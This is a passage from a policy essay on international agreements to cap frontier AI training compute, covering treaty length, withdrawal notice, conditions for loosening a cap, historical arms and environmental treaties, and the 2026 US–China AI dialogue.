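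Safety research, monitoring devices and chips that serve customers but train models badly are closer to clean technology, since they make restraint easier. A developer might invest less in them if it expected that investing would lead to a tighter limit, so a longer agreement would encourage investment. In any case, the standard model already predicts that all parties will sign when there are only two or three, so a pact between the United States and China does not need the threat of a short-term agreement to overcome this kind of free riding.

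Harstad finds that the best treaty length is shorter when future damage is harder to predict, because a long treaty fixes limits before anyone knows what they should be. He also describes a way to avoid much of this trade-off, which is to keep the old limits in force until the parties agree on new ones. Countries can then respond to new information, and one that has prepared for tight limits has a stronger bargaining position because it can accept the old terms if talks fail. A compute pact designed this way would start with a low cap that continues by default and is raised only by agreement.

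### When members may leave and when the limit loosens

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a less binding agreement. The proposal assumes that NATO's members and China sign a cap on training compute, that no member can switch off another's chips, and that some state outside the pact might still develop frontier AI. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

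Past treaties offer little guidance on this. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending it because it had done its job. They mainly say how a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke rates several possible conditions for loosening a compute limit:

| The limit loosens when | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
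|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Poorly | Yes | Moderately |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Moderately | Yes | Moderately |
| A joint global AI project exists | Moderately | Yes | Poorly |
| Safety has progressed enough | Well | Partly | Moderately |

The best measure of risk is also the one states would dispute most. A record without incidents is easier to check, but it would be compiled while the strongest systems were illegal, so it would offer little evidence about what happens once the limit rises. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also deliberately cause an incident.

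Finke's agreement would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after "extraordinary events". Finke bases the period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Without such an outsider, Finke would omit the clause.

A short notice period protects a member against outsiders but gives it little warning if another member leaves. If the agreement capped only training runs, a state could have huge numbers of chips serving customers and switch them to training on the day its notice expired. The other members would have had four months to prepare, less than the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. If the agreement capped the total stock of chips, a state would gain less by leaving suddenly.

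The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required much longer notice. It was to last at least 14 years, and any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan did so in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Two years gave the other navies enough time to plan new ships, but in AI it would span several generations of models.

The proposed five-year term also looks long beside Gan's main example, in which a pause stopped being worthwhile after about 19 months. Developers who expect the agreement to end will also prepare for its expiry, a weakness Finke acknowledges. Keeping the old cap by default would reduce this problem, but governments might then hesitate to sign a cap that a rival could refuse to relax.

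### What waiting costs, and what going first costs

If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as quarterly chip sales do, chips sold during a two-year delay will make up 84% of the stock by the end of it. Inspectors would have to find all of those chips unless sellers had kept track of them.

Delay therefore does great harm to monitoring, and the parties could avoid most of that harm by registering new chips now, without agreeing on any limit. Whether delaying the limit also does harm depends on what an early limit would restrain. A strict cap signed only by countries with no frontier developer saves no time.

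Founders that have large training runs to restrain risk losing their lead. They could reduce that risk by letting the cap lapse if an outsider came close to reaching it. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, an outsider whose training runs are half the size of the cap would reach it in about five months, slightly longer than Finke's notice period. Letting the cap lapse in time works only if members can see how large the outsider's runs are.

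Early rules may last, as the third premise claims, but that can make them harder for others to accept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited nuclear-weapon status to the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. India called this discriminatory and has never signed. A compute pact that froze every country's computing power at current levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much as China, and China would have good reason to see the pact as serving American interests.

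Latecomers can also demand payment, and in the standard model the payment they need rises as the coalition grows. In the earlier example with ten countries, the fourth member of a strict coalition would need 600 to be no worse off for joining. The sixth would need 3,000 and the tenth 12,600. The nine existing members would together gain 30,600 if the tenth joined, so they could afford to pay it, but each might then ask why it was not paid too. China and India did well by waiting to join the Montreal Protocol until rich countries had agreed to a fund.

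A signed limit could also make people feel safer than they are. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a cap on training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, by the end of a five-year agreement developers could legally build models that would take 243 times the cap to train with today's algorithms. Progress might be slower without large experiments, but a government that stopped paying attention after signing would miss much of the remaining risk. A broad, mild agreement carries this danger too, perhaps more so, because it promises less and more countries can claim credit for it.

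### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose signatures matter most, began talking about AI again in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

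When Xi visited Washington in September, China and the US agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name of the talks. The White House uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council uses "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, without mentioning a limit.

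On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

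The incident channel is still vague. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week after his speech, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to tell its main rival that it had lost control of a model.

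Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is more hopeful, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks and does not specify the guardrails.

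The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. The two governments also do not appear to have announced any results from the dialogue session due in November.

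Xi's position sounds closer to a treaty than Trump's, but it is easier for the country that is behind to support, and Xi has not publicly offered to cap Chinese computing power. Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

So far, the two governments have a weak agreement between very few parties. Weak agreements have sometimes led to strong ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed no binding cuts on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban that August, although they had been negotiating the ban for years and did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The 1992 climate convention led to Kyoto and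 Paris, which have achieved much less.

The ozone and climate conventions gave their members a forum for negotiating binding limits. The US–China dialogue has no such task yet, but it could still help with two obstacles to a compute pact. Warnings about accidents would give both governments better evidence of the danger, and comparing tests could help them agree on what to measure. Neither government would learn how many chips the other has, though. Exchanging chip counts, or jointly testing inspections at one data centre in each country, would be a clearer step towards a limit, and neither side would have to slow down first.
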